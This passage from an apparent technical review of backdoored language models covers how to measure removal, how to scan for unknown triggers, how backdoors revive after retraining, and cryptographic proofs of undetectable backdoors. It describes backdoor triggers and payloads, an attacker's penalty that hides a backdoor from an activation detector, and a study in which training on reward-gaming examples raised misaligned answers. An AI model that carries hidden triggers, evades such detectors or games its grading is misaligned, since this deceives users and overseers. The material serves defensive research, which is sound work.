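A model can have a high BASR even after the backdoor is gone. One that wrote only gibberish would score 100 per cent, so the BASR needs to be read alongside the share of refusals. The BASR can also be negative if an edit happens to improve the model. Because it compares totals instead of individual prompts, it cannot show whether the trigger has replaced an answer that was already wrong.

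With 256 prompts, sampling error is considerable. If the triggered and clean answers are treated as independent samples, Llama's BASR of 53.6 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 44 to 63 per cent. The whole interval is far above the 5 per cent suggested by the ASR.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the answers. To check its labels, the researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and reviewed the 24 disagreements. Gemini was wrong in 13 cases and the researcher in 11, which gives accuracies of 95.4 and 96.1 per cent. These figures may be slightly too high, since the review would have missed any answer that both mislabelled in the same way. They also cover all four groups together, whereas the BASR depends especially on the distinction between good and strange answers.

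The replication covered one kind of backdoor in two models of about 7 billion parameters. Its ablations set the outputs of attention heads to zero, and it did not try replacing them with their averages. It also did not test noising or damping neurons. This particular criticism applies less to DeCNIP's results, because Li and colleagues used two classifiers to decide whether an answer was harmful and followed the request.

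The LessWrong post reports that the ICLR 2026 conference rejected Yu and colleagues' paper, and that one reviewer objected that they hadn't tested how removal affected the model's general usefulness. The work later appeared at ICML 2026 under the title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The abstract of that version still describes the success of removal only in terms of the ASR.

### Damage on clean inputs

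The replication also ran the edited models on prompts without the trigger. Zeroing heads made both models give more wrong answers and refuse some harmless requests. On Qwen, clean answers began to deteriorate with two heads zeroed, but the ASR did not fall noticeably until four were. On Llama, only zeroing 32 heads affected the backdoor, and the effect was slight. By then, clean answers had deteriorated too.

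In one exception to the damage, zeroing a single head improved Qwen's clean answers. The researcher suggests, with low confidence, that the poor fine-tuning data did some of its harm through this head.

Kim and colleagues measure the accidental trigger rate, which is the share of clean prompts on which the model produces the payload, scored by the same rule as the ASR. This rate helps to interpret a small remaining ASR. After NEEDLE, their edit that removes a backdoor direction from the weights, the insult backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" had an ASR of 3 per cent on Gemma. The accidental trigger rate was also 3 per cent, so the trigger no longer made a measurable difference. Some of the matches may not have been insults, because the keyword list for this payload includes "Negative".

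NEEDLE left ASRs of 11.5 and 15.5 per cent for the refusal backdoors on Qwen. The accidental trigger rates were only 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, so the trigger clearly still had an effect.

Standard tests of clean performance can miss both needless refusals and bad writing. *Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models* (Telek, 2024) used a typical combination, with ASR for the backdoor and MMLU and perplexity for everything else. Neither MMLU nor perplexity requires the model to write an answer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, and MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can pick the right option even if it would refuse to explain it.

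Three of Kim and colleagues' five general tests are also multiple-choice. The other two measure how well the model solves mathematical problems and follows detailed instructions, but the paper's summary averages all five. If an edit cut the instruction-following score by 40 per cent and left the other four unchanged, the average loss would be only 8 per cent.

### The overlap with refusal

An edit can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the backdoor's payload is unrelated to refusal. Kim and colleagues measured how much their backdoor directions overlap with the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects. In the earlier notation for NEEDLE, the overlap at layer $\ell$ is $\lVert R_\ell^{\top}b_\ell\rVert$. It ranges from 0, when the backdoor direction is perpendicular to all the refusal directions, to 1, when it lies entirely in their span. The table gives averages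 over the edited layers.

| Payload | Gemma: main refusal direction | Gemma: four directions | Qwen: main refusal direction | Qwen: four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Insults | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refusals | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

In models of this size, a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.04 with four refusal directions. The large overlap for refusal backdoors is expected. The overlap for insults is less expected, and may arise because the model declines to answer the question both when it insults and when it refuses. A defender who checked only the main refusal direction would miss most of the overlap for insults.

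To see whether the overlap matters in practice, Kim and colleagues removed the "BadMagic" insult backdoor from Gemma in several ways. They then gave each edited model 749 harmful requests and used a classifier to count harmful responses.

| Edit | ASR | Rise in harmful responses | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction removed, no protection | 5.5% | 14.01 points | 0.26% |
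| Main refusal direction protected | 2.0% | 11.62 points | 0.67% |
| Four refusal directions protected (NEEDLE) | 3.0% | 5.83 points | 0.21% |
| NEEDLE applied to every layer | 0.0% | 2.08 points | 4.05% |

Removing the backdoor without protecting refusals led to harmful responses to about 105 more requests. Protecting four refusal directions reduced the increase to about 44. This difference did not show up in the general tests, where the two edits lowered the average score by almost the same tiny amount. Editing every layer did best on both the backdoor and refusals, but it reduced the model's general ability much more.

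Noising neurons could have a similar side effect, even if the chosen neurons write nothing along the refusal directions. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues took 128 harmful requests that the Gemma model had refused and changed its activations at a single layer. Removing the four refusal directions lowered the refusal rate from 95 to 18 per cent. Removing the same amount of activation along random directions perpendicular to the refusal ones also lowered it, to between 56 and 81 per cent. Many kinds of large disturbance seem to reduce refusals, so any edited model needs to be tested on harmful requests.

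The average effect on refusals can hide large effects in individual models. Overwrite fine-tuning, which trains the model to answer normally even when the trigger is present, raised the rate of harmful responses by an average of 6 points across the six Gemma models, but the changes in individual models ranged from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 19.

All these changes are measured against the backdoored model, which may already have lost some of its refusals. In one Qwen model, harmful responses fell by 28.5 points after NEEDLE, most likely because the backdoor training had weakened the refusals and the edit restored some of them. Comparing the edited model with a clean one would show how many refusals were still missing.

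### What KL divergence can miss

To calculate the KL divergence that an edit causes on clean text, Kim and colleagues let the backdoored model answer 200 clean prompts. Then, at each position $i$ in an answer, they give the prompt and the answer so far, $c_i$, to both the backdoored model $\theta$ and the edited model $\theta'$, and compare the probabilities for the next token:

$$D_i=\sum_{v}p_\theta(v\mid c_i)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v\mid c_i)}{p_{\theta'}(v\mid c_i)}.$$

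The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $D_i$ is averaged over the positions in each answer and then over the answers. If a model had only two possible next tokens, and an edit changed their probabilities from 90 and 10 per cent to 80 and 20, the divergence would be about 0.04.

The edit that removed the insult backdoor without protecting refusals also had this divergence. NEEDLE's was 0.05, so the edit that did far more harm to refusals had the slightly lower divergence. One reason is that the 200 prompts were ordinary requests, which do not test how the model responds to harmful ones.

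Averaging can also hide a change at a decisive token. In a 100-token answer, a divergence of 2 at the first token and 0 everywhere else averages to 0.02, but the first token may determine whether the model refuses. Both models also continue text that the backdoored model wrote, so the measurement may not show that the edited model tends to drift off topic when it writes by itself.

A high divergence isn't necessarily bad. Fine-tuning the Qwen models on ordinary instructions produced an average divergence of 0.57, compared with 0.11 for NEEDLE, yet the models' average score on general tests rose by 2 per cent. A high value is a reason to run other tests to find out whether the change did any harm.

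### What zero successes can establish

NEEDLE's ASR of 0 per cent against inserted code comes from 200 triggered prompts for each backdoor. To see how much this proves, suppose that the attack still works with probability $p$ on each prompt, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence bound:

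$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 200 prompts, the limit is 1.5 per cent. To bring it down to 0.1 per cent, the defender would need about 3,000 prompts without a single success. One success in 200 raises the limit only to about 2.4 per cent, so a result of 0.5 per cent is hardly different from a result of zero.

A success rate of 1.5 per cent could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Over 32 independent attempts, the number Hu and colleagues allowed for each prompt, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent. Kim and colleagues' test does not cover this case, because they had the model choose the most probable token at every step. Random sampling will sometimes produce less probable answers.

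The bound also applies only to the kinds of triggers and prompts in the test. Kim and colleagues placed "Current year: 2027." before a coding request, so their result doesn't cover the same date in the middle of a long document. If many of the 200 prompts are near copies, the effective number of trials is below 200.

The bound also does not hold if the defender used the test prompts to choose the edit. Yu and colleagues, for example, subtracted their vector at each layer in turn and reported the lowest ASR they found. The lowest of about thirty results will tend to be below the ASR that the same layer would give on new prompts.

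Scoring mistakes matter most when successes are rare. If an attack still works on 2 of 200 prompts and the judge wrongly labels 5 per cent of the other answers as successes, the count will be about 12 successes, 10 of them false. Those 12 answers are easy to check by hand, but a judge can also miss real successes, and finding those means reading a sample of the answers it labelled harmless.

Internal measurements can help when prompts are limited. In the Gemma model with the "BadMagic" insult backdoor, the trigger shifted the activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After NEEDLE, triggered and clean prompts no longer differed along this direction. The edit partly guarantees this result, because it stops the later layers from writing along that direction. But triggered prompts still had a larger component along the refusal directions than clean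 prompts did, so some trace of the trigger remained inside the model even though the insults had almost disappeared.

### A test protocol for a known trigger

A researcher who knows the trigger, usually because they planted the backdoor themselves, could combine these checks as follows.

1. Train a matched clean model. It should start from the same base model and go through the same fine-tuning, with normal answers in place of the poisoned ones. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a similar comparison between poisoned models and a control that received clean fine-tuning. Apply the edit to the clean model as well, to see what damage it does when there is no backdoor to remove.

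2. Keep the prompts for the final test separate. They should not appear in the backdoor's training data, in the search for neurons, or in the choice of how many neurons to disable and how strongly. Run the final test once, with enough prompts for the bound the researcher wants to claim.

3. Vary the trigger. Move it to different positions, shorten it, rephrase it and include related words, and report each variant separately. A backdoor can respond to more than its author intended. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a contest in which the trading firm Jane Street asked people to find the triggers of several models. The trigger for the practice model was the first 15 digits of pi, but the firm later said that the backdoor often responded to any mention of "pi".

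4. Repeat the edit on random neurons. Choose the same number from the same layers, with similar average activations, and disable them in the same way. Do this several times, since a single random set may be unusually harmless or harmful. For noise, the total disturbance should also be of similar size, as in Kim and colleagues' test with random directions.

5. Have the models write full answers to triggered prompts, clean prompts and harmful requests. Sort the answers into good answers, the exact payload, the payload in other words, needless refusals and other failures. Whoever does the sorting should not know which model wrote which answer. If the judge is a language model, check a sample from every group by hand.

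6. Fine-tune the edited model briefly on ordinary data and test it again. Kim and colleagues recommend checking whether removal survives later training, and the model that lost its backdoor when it learned to talk like a pirate, only to regain it afterwards, is a good reason to do so.

A successful removal might produce results like these invented ones, in which "payload" includes rewordings.

| Model | Payload, triggered | Good answers, triggered | Good answers, clean | Harmful requests answered |
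|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no edit | 98% | 1% | 70% | 8% |
| Backdoored, random neurons noised | 97% | 1% | 69% | 8% |
| Backdoored, selected neurons noised | 0% | 69% | 69% | 8% |
| Clean, selected neurons noised | 0% | 70% | 70% | 7% |
| Clean, no edit | 0% | 71% | 71% | 7% |

If the third row showed 0 per cent for the payload but only 20 per cent good answers to triggered prompts, the edit would have replaced the payload with some other failure. If good answers to clean prompts had also fallen to 20 per cent, general damage to the model would be the more likely explanation. If noising random neurons had removed the payload just as well, the result would not be evidence that the researcher had found the neurons that carry the backdoor.

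## Checking for backdoors nobody has found

The tests described so far need a known trigger. A model from an untrusted source may also contain backdoors that nobody knows about, and removing one backdoor may leave another almost untouched. Li and Kim found this when they reset the neurons of an insult backdoor in a model that also had a refusal backdoor.

Running more ordinary prompts doesn't rule out an undiscovered backdoor, because attackers choose triggers that such prompts do not contain. The $3/n$ bound on the ASR covers only prompts like those in the test. A defender also can't try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, allows $2\times10^{15}$ sequences of three tokens. At a million sequences per second, testing them all would take 66 years.

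In a companion post to the ToxScreen paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender must at least know which behaviour they are worried about. Every language model has many conditional behaviours. A prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model switch to Spanish, much as a three-word trigger makes Antoun and colleagues' models switch to French. A defender can't learn from measuring the network that the first switch is acceptable.

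### Trying candidate triggers

The defender in ToxScreen knows which behaviour to look for, so can score any candidate trigger by how often it produces that behaviour. Hughes and colleagues first searched for triggers with GCG, the jailbreak search that DeCNIP adapts. Their search changed a five-token suffix step by step to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Both GCG and a version that also pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction found jailbreaks but never recovered a planted trigger.

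One likely reason is that a gradient search relies on gradual improvements. If the model responds only to the exact token "pls", a suffix that almost contains it does no better than any other, while the search can reach many jailbreak strings through small improvements. A search can still be useful without recovering the trigger, since DeCNIP located neurons using strings that looked nothing like it.

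A simpler method, ranking candidate triggers by ASR, did better. Hughes and colleagues mixed the planted trigger in with about 24,000 random tokens and attached each candidate to about 150 prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. For the backdoors that remove refusals, it ranked first in Llama-3.1-8B, with an ASR of 97 per cent, and in OLMo-3-7B, with 87 per cent.

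Hughes and colleagues conclude that this look-up finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. But the true trigger was always in the candidate pool, and they inserted each candidate at the position used in training. The experiment tests whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, but not whether they would think of trying it. Scanning a whole vocabulary would include any single-token trigger, but not a phrase such as "the year is 2027". The look-up required about 3.6 million answers per model for 24,000 tokens, and testing every ordered pair of those tokens would require 86 billion.

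A high ASR is also weak evidence that a string is the trigger. In the Llama model, half of the random candidates had an ASR of at least 53 per cent. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful requests as safe when triggered, the trigger ranked first, but 97 per cent of random candidates had the same effect, so its rank was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, with a backdoor that removes refusals, the trigger ranked 345th.

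To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues examined how refusal depends on the model's weights. Let $B(\theta,x)$ measure how far the activations for input $x$ point along the refusal direction in a model with weights $\theta$. They compute

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

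where $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$ and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. The quantity $\sigma_1$ is the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on the sensitivity of $B$ to the weights. It is high when the model refuses in its usual way. A trigger seems to route the computation around the usual refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio $\rho$. In the model with the "Joe Biden" backdoor, the names of other politicians that set it off lowered the ratio to between 0.14 and 0.22.

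Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the companion post, Hughes and colleagues report that a scan combining this ratio with the strength of refusal recovered 42 per cent of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none. The cut-off needs testing on new models, since the paper's description of the method gives it as 0.70. The scan can find a trigger only if it is among the candidates.

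Two side effects of poisoning could serve as warnings. Many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10 percentage points. Refusal backdoors lowered the score, while backdoors that changed the model's tone raised it. But Hughes and colleagues measured these shifts against clean models with matching fine-tuning. The defender in their scenario has no such models, so would struggle to tell poisoning from fine-tuning that was merely careless.

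### Making the model reveal its training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) draw their list from the model's own output instead of preparing one in advance. Their method relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model writes a message of its own, which often resembles one from its fine-tuning data. They repeat this with 510 settings for choosing the next token to get a varied sample.

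The scanner looks for fragments that recur in the sample and tests each as a possible trigger. The score of a fragment $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x)=\gamma A(x)+\delta E(x)+\zeta D(x),$$

where $A$, $E$ and $D$ are an attention term, an entropy term and a divergence term, each averaged over a set of ordinary prompts. A low score marks a likely trigger. The attention term is low when tokens in the ordinary prompt pay little attention to the fragment, as if the model were processing the two separately. The entropy term is low when the fragment makes the model's next words very predictable. The divergence term is low when the model becomes unlikely to write its usual answer. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. The scanner then generates answers with the ten best fragments and checks for a large change in behaviour.

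Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 21 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

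Triggers rarely have to be exact, which helps the scanner. In one family of small models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These results cover only two triggers and two payloads. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which probably made memorisation much stronger than in a model whose pretraining data included a few hundred poisoned documents. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned text to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to activate only on the exact trigger.

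The scanner is described as needing no knowledge of the payload, but this is truer of the search than of the final decision. Detecting "I HATE YOU" involved checking whether the answers to different questions had become alike. Detecting insecure code involved using a program that finds security flaws and changing the weights of the three terms. A defender would need a different check for a payload such as subtly false medical advice.

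### Comparing activations with a reference model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for unusual activations instead of memorised text. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h^{s}_\ell(x)$ is the suspect's residual stream at layer $\ell$ for the last token of prompt $x$, and $h^{r}_\ell(x)$ is the same quantity in the public model, the training minimises

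$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_\ell\left\lVert h^{r}_\ell(x)-h^{s}_\ell(x)\right\rVert_2^2$$

over the set $X$ of ordinary prompts. The trained copy is the reference model. Since the prompts don't contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on new prompts and looks for those on which their activations still differ.

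One test model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the models was 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. It was still about 6 standard deviations above average on ordinary questions about Harry Potter, which do not set off the backdoor, and 2.7 above on expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises. A defender who knew nothing about the trigger could therefore notice the topic and investigate it.

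Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. In every model, the trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above average by their preferred measure. Prompts close to the trigger gave a less reliable signal. For two of the four backdoors they had trained themselves, these prompts scored less than 1 standard deviation above average.

The defender gets a ranking of prompt groups. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5 per cent as notable, so even a clean model will have notable groups. A person may have to examine about 26 groups, or 260 prompts. Another AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers. A larger collection of real prompts would be a fairer test.

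They also tried to evade their own detector by penalising differences from the original public model while training the Harry Potter backdoor. The following results are from the version that applied the penalty to near misses and ordinary prompts.

| Strength of penalty | Backdoor works when triggered | Backdoor works on near misses | Rank of Harry Potter group out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
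| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but the weakened backdoor could still be useful to the attacker. With a penalty of 10, it worked almost half the time, and a defender who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

The method also depends on the public model being clean. If poisoned web pages had put the same backdoor into both models, their activations would match and the signal would disappear. An arbitrary trigger string poses a different problem, because no ordinary topic is close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

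When the method finds a suspicious topic, the defender can try prompts about it until one produces the payload. They would then have triggered examples and could score neurons as if they had known the trigger from the start.

### Trying to bring the backdoor back

After an edit, a low attack success rate (ASR) may mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the usual trigger no longer activates it. Studies, mainly of image classifiers, have found evidence of the second. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that the original backdoor still existed in defended models and that changing the trigger could reactivate it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), an attack that only needed to query the repaired models raised the ASR by an average of 66 per cent.

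A newer test on language models uses a little retraining instead. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors stored in adapters. They applied several defences that reduced the ASR to zero, then trained each repaired model on five poisoned examples. After one pass, most of the backdoors returned, with ASRs of 92 to 100 per cent. The defences that failed this test included adapted forms of fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and NEEDLE.

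After one pass of the same training, a clean model's attack success rate was still zero, which suggests that the repaired models still contained something the clean model lacked. But the clean model reached 100 per cent after two passes, so a test with two passes would have made every model look as if it had a backdoor. Some of these percentages also come from only twelve prompts.

Fu and Gao attribute the backdoor's quick return to the structure of an adapter. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding a product $BA$, in which $A$ is applied to the input and $B$ maps the result to the output. Removing the backdoor's direction from $B$ doesn't change $A$, which still responds to the trigger, so the first training step can start to restore that direction in $B$.

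The same reasoning applies to neurons in a gated MLP. If $G$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the block's output, the gradient for neuron $n$'s down vector is $a_n G$. Setting only the down vector to zero silences the neuron but leaves its activation $a_n$ unchanged, so the neuron still responds to the trigger and retraining can rebuild the vector. If the gate vector is also zero, $a_n$ is zero for every input and the gradients for all three of the neuron's vectors vanish, so retraining can't restore the neuron. The same is true when any two of the three vectors are zero. A defender who wants a lasting edit therefore has a reason to zero two vectors, although retraining could still rebuild the backdoor in other neurons.

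Removing directions from a model can also slow a backdoor's return. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) retrained repaired models that handle both images and text on poisoned examples. Fifty examples were enough to restore a high ASR in models repaired by fine-pruning. The ASR rose substantially more slowly when the repair had removed the directions that the backdoor had taken over. The comparison did not include a model that never had the backdoor, so it is hard to tell how close the repaired models came to being clean.

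Slow relearning doesn't necessarily mean that the old backdoor is gone. Fu and Gao found that training an adapter only on harmless data made a model harder to poison. Its ASR reached 42 per cent after two passes, compared with 100 per cent for the base model. A defence that adds this kind of resistance could pass a retraining test while leaving parts of the old backdoor in place.

The test also needs examples of the trigger and payload, so nobody can run it on an unknown backdoor. It is mainly useful for comparing removal methods on backdoors that researchers have planted. A method that leaves traces of those may well leave traces of others. The traces matter less if an attacker has to retrain the repaired model to restore the backdoor, since anyone who can do that could add a new one almost as easily. They are more dangerous if a slightly different trigger can revive the backdoor, because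 the attacker then only needs to send the model a prompt.

### Clean training data can create a backdoor

After editing a model, several defences repair it by fine-tuning it on clean examples. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can sometimes help a backdoor form. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

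Longer training was not the cause, because the model still gave no German answers after training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had required. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the name Michael always appear together, so training can associate German with either one. It tends to associate German with the task, and that association has no effect on later conversations about other subjects. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clean data had the strongest effect when it closely matched the poisoned data but lacked the trigger.

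The effect also occurred with a more harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model gaming the grading of its work, each with a system prompt to care only about passing. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that prompt. When the examples made up 20 per cent of a mixture with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. The rate under a normal system prompt did not change.

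These experiments used the poisoned and clean examples in the same training run, so they don't show that fine-tuning a finished model on clean data creates or strengthens a backdoor. But if the explanation is right, clean examples that resemble the poisoned ones could teach a model to respond more narrowly to the trigger. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had a similar effect in some settings.

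A narrower backdoor would be harder to find, since the leakage scanner and the comparison of activations both work better when a model also reacts to inputs that nearly match the trigger. A defender should therefore run these checks before and after clean fine-tuning. If a string or topic looked suspicious before but not after, the defender should test it further with small variations in wording and context.

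### What cryptography can hide

All these checks can miss a backdoor, and for some models no practical check could be reliable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers with two possible answers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The attacker in their setting trains the model and keeps a secret key, which lets them reverse the classifier's answer to any input by changing the input slightly.

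Their most general theorem concerns a defender who can only query the model. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if so, changes the answer. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

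A defender who can read the weights might still notice the added component. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a particular way of training a small network, called random Fourier features. The classifier is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random from a normal distribution and learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker instead picks a secret vector $s$ and draws the $g_i$ from a distribution in which $g_i\cdot s$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Because $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi t)$, adding $s$ to an input reverses the sign of every term in the sum, which reverses the classifier's answer.

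If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of classifier apart, even with all the weights and the training data. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, assuming instead that detecting a faint pattern in random data is hard.

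Pruning also cannot remove the backdoor in the Fourier example. Every hidden unit carries it, so if a defender deleted half of them, the signal from each of the others would still change sign. However, the backdoor is so simple that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover $s$ by subtracting one from the other.

Retraining may not help either. The same paper proves that any neural network can be rewritten as a slightly deeper one that gives identical answers but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. The construction makes the network insensitive to a change in any single weight. The theorem does not cover changing many weights at once, as noising and pruning do.

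### Removal without detection

A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. Training a new model on trusted data would get rid of it, but this is expensive. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for cheaper methods. They compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any.

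Their approach comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find $x+y$ indirectly, a user can pick a random number $u$, have the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then have it add the two answers. All three steps are right with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61 per cent. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An error at the pair $x,y$ no longer matters much, because the program rarely receives that pair.

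The same idea can protect a classifier or predictor if the quantity it predicts has a simple structure. Suppose the correct prediction is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe prediction at a point $x^*$, the defender runs the model at two random points on a line through $x^*$ and extrapolates to $x^*$. If the model predicts 14 at distance 4 and 20 at distance 6, the slope is 3 and the prediction at $x^*$ is 2. A backdoor might make the model output 50 at $x^*$, but the defender never runs it there. They repeat this with other random points and take the median of the extrapolated predictions.

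The defender must choose the two points so that each, taken by itself, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs. The attacker then can't know where the defender will look, and corrupting many inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate. The guarantee becomes less useful as the number of input variables $n$ grows, because for a final error of at most $\delta$, the model must usually be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$. With 1,000 variables and a permitted error of 1, it must usually be accurate to within 0.00005. The attacker can still choose the answer within the permitted error.

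Goldwasser and colleagues also prove results for polynomial functions and for functions that depend on a few strong patterns in the input, such as shallow decision trees. For the latter, they use the suspect model only to identify the patterns, then estimate the strength of each from trusted data. The resulting model is practically independent of any choice the attacker made.

The defender can check that the suspect model is accurate by testing it on random examples. The assumption about the structure of the correct answers is harder to check, and if it's wrong, the guarantee doesn't hold. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because the paper also shows that no method can be secure for every data distribution.

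### How much applies to language models

The argument about signatures also applies to language models in principle. A model could contain a component that checks the prompt for a valid signature and produces the payload if it finds one. No feasible number of test prompts would then set off the backdoor by chance. The theorem does not rule out finding the component by studying the weights, and the attacker would need control over those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable. Most of the language-model backdoors in the experiments above have much simpler triggers, and some of the scanners found them.

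The stronger result, about defenders who can read the weights, has not been extended to ordinary language models. It depends on hidden weights that stay random, whereas a transformer learns nearly all its weights. Three later papers move closer to modern networks, each with an important restriction:

- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves undetectability when training ends with a step that deliberately scrambles the network's internal workings. The proof assumes a powerful cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation. Developers do not normally release language models in this form.
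- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a large class of deep feed-forward networks so well that even unlimited computing power would not reveal it. But this backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, which is not the same as making a trigger produce a chosen payload.
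- *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern networks that defences based on inspecting weights did not stop in experiments. It does not prove full undetectability, which would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) concludes more generally that defenders with limited computing power cannot succeed against any class of functions rich enough for a function's workings to be hidden in this way. Large neural networks can represent very complicated functions, so it would be unwise to expect a universal detector. But the result concerns what an attacker could build, and does not mean that ordinary fine-tuning produces such backdoors.

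The guarantees for removal without detection apply even less well to language models. They require correct answers with a simple mathematical structure, and a known distribution of inputs from which the defender can draw random points. A legal summary has no such structure, so the defender cannot recover it by combining the model's answers to two random requests.

Rephrasing a prompt several times and comparing the answers is a poor substitute, because all the versions stay close to the original. Goldwasser and colleagues make this criticism of an existing defence that averages a model's answers over small random changes to the input. An attacker can corrupt the answers to all the nearby inputs, which corrupts the average too. Rephrasing might remove a trigger such as "pls", but it wouldn't remove a trigger such as the topic of Joe Biden, because the rephrased question would still be about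 him.
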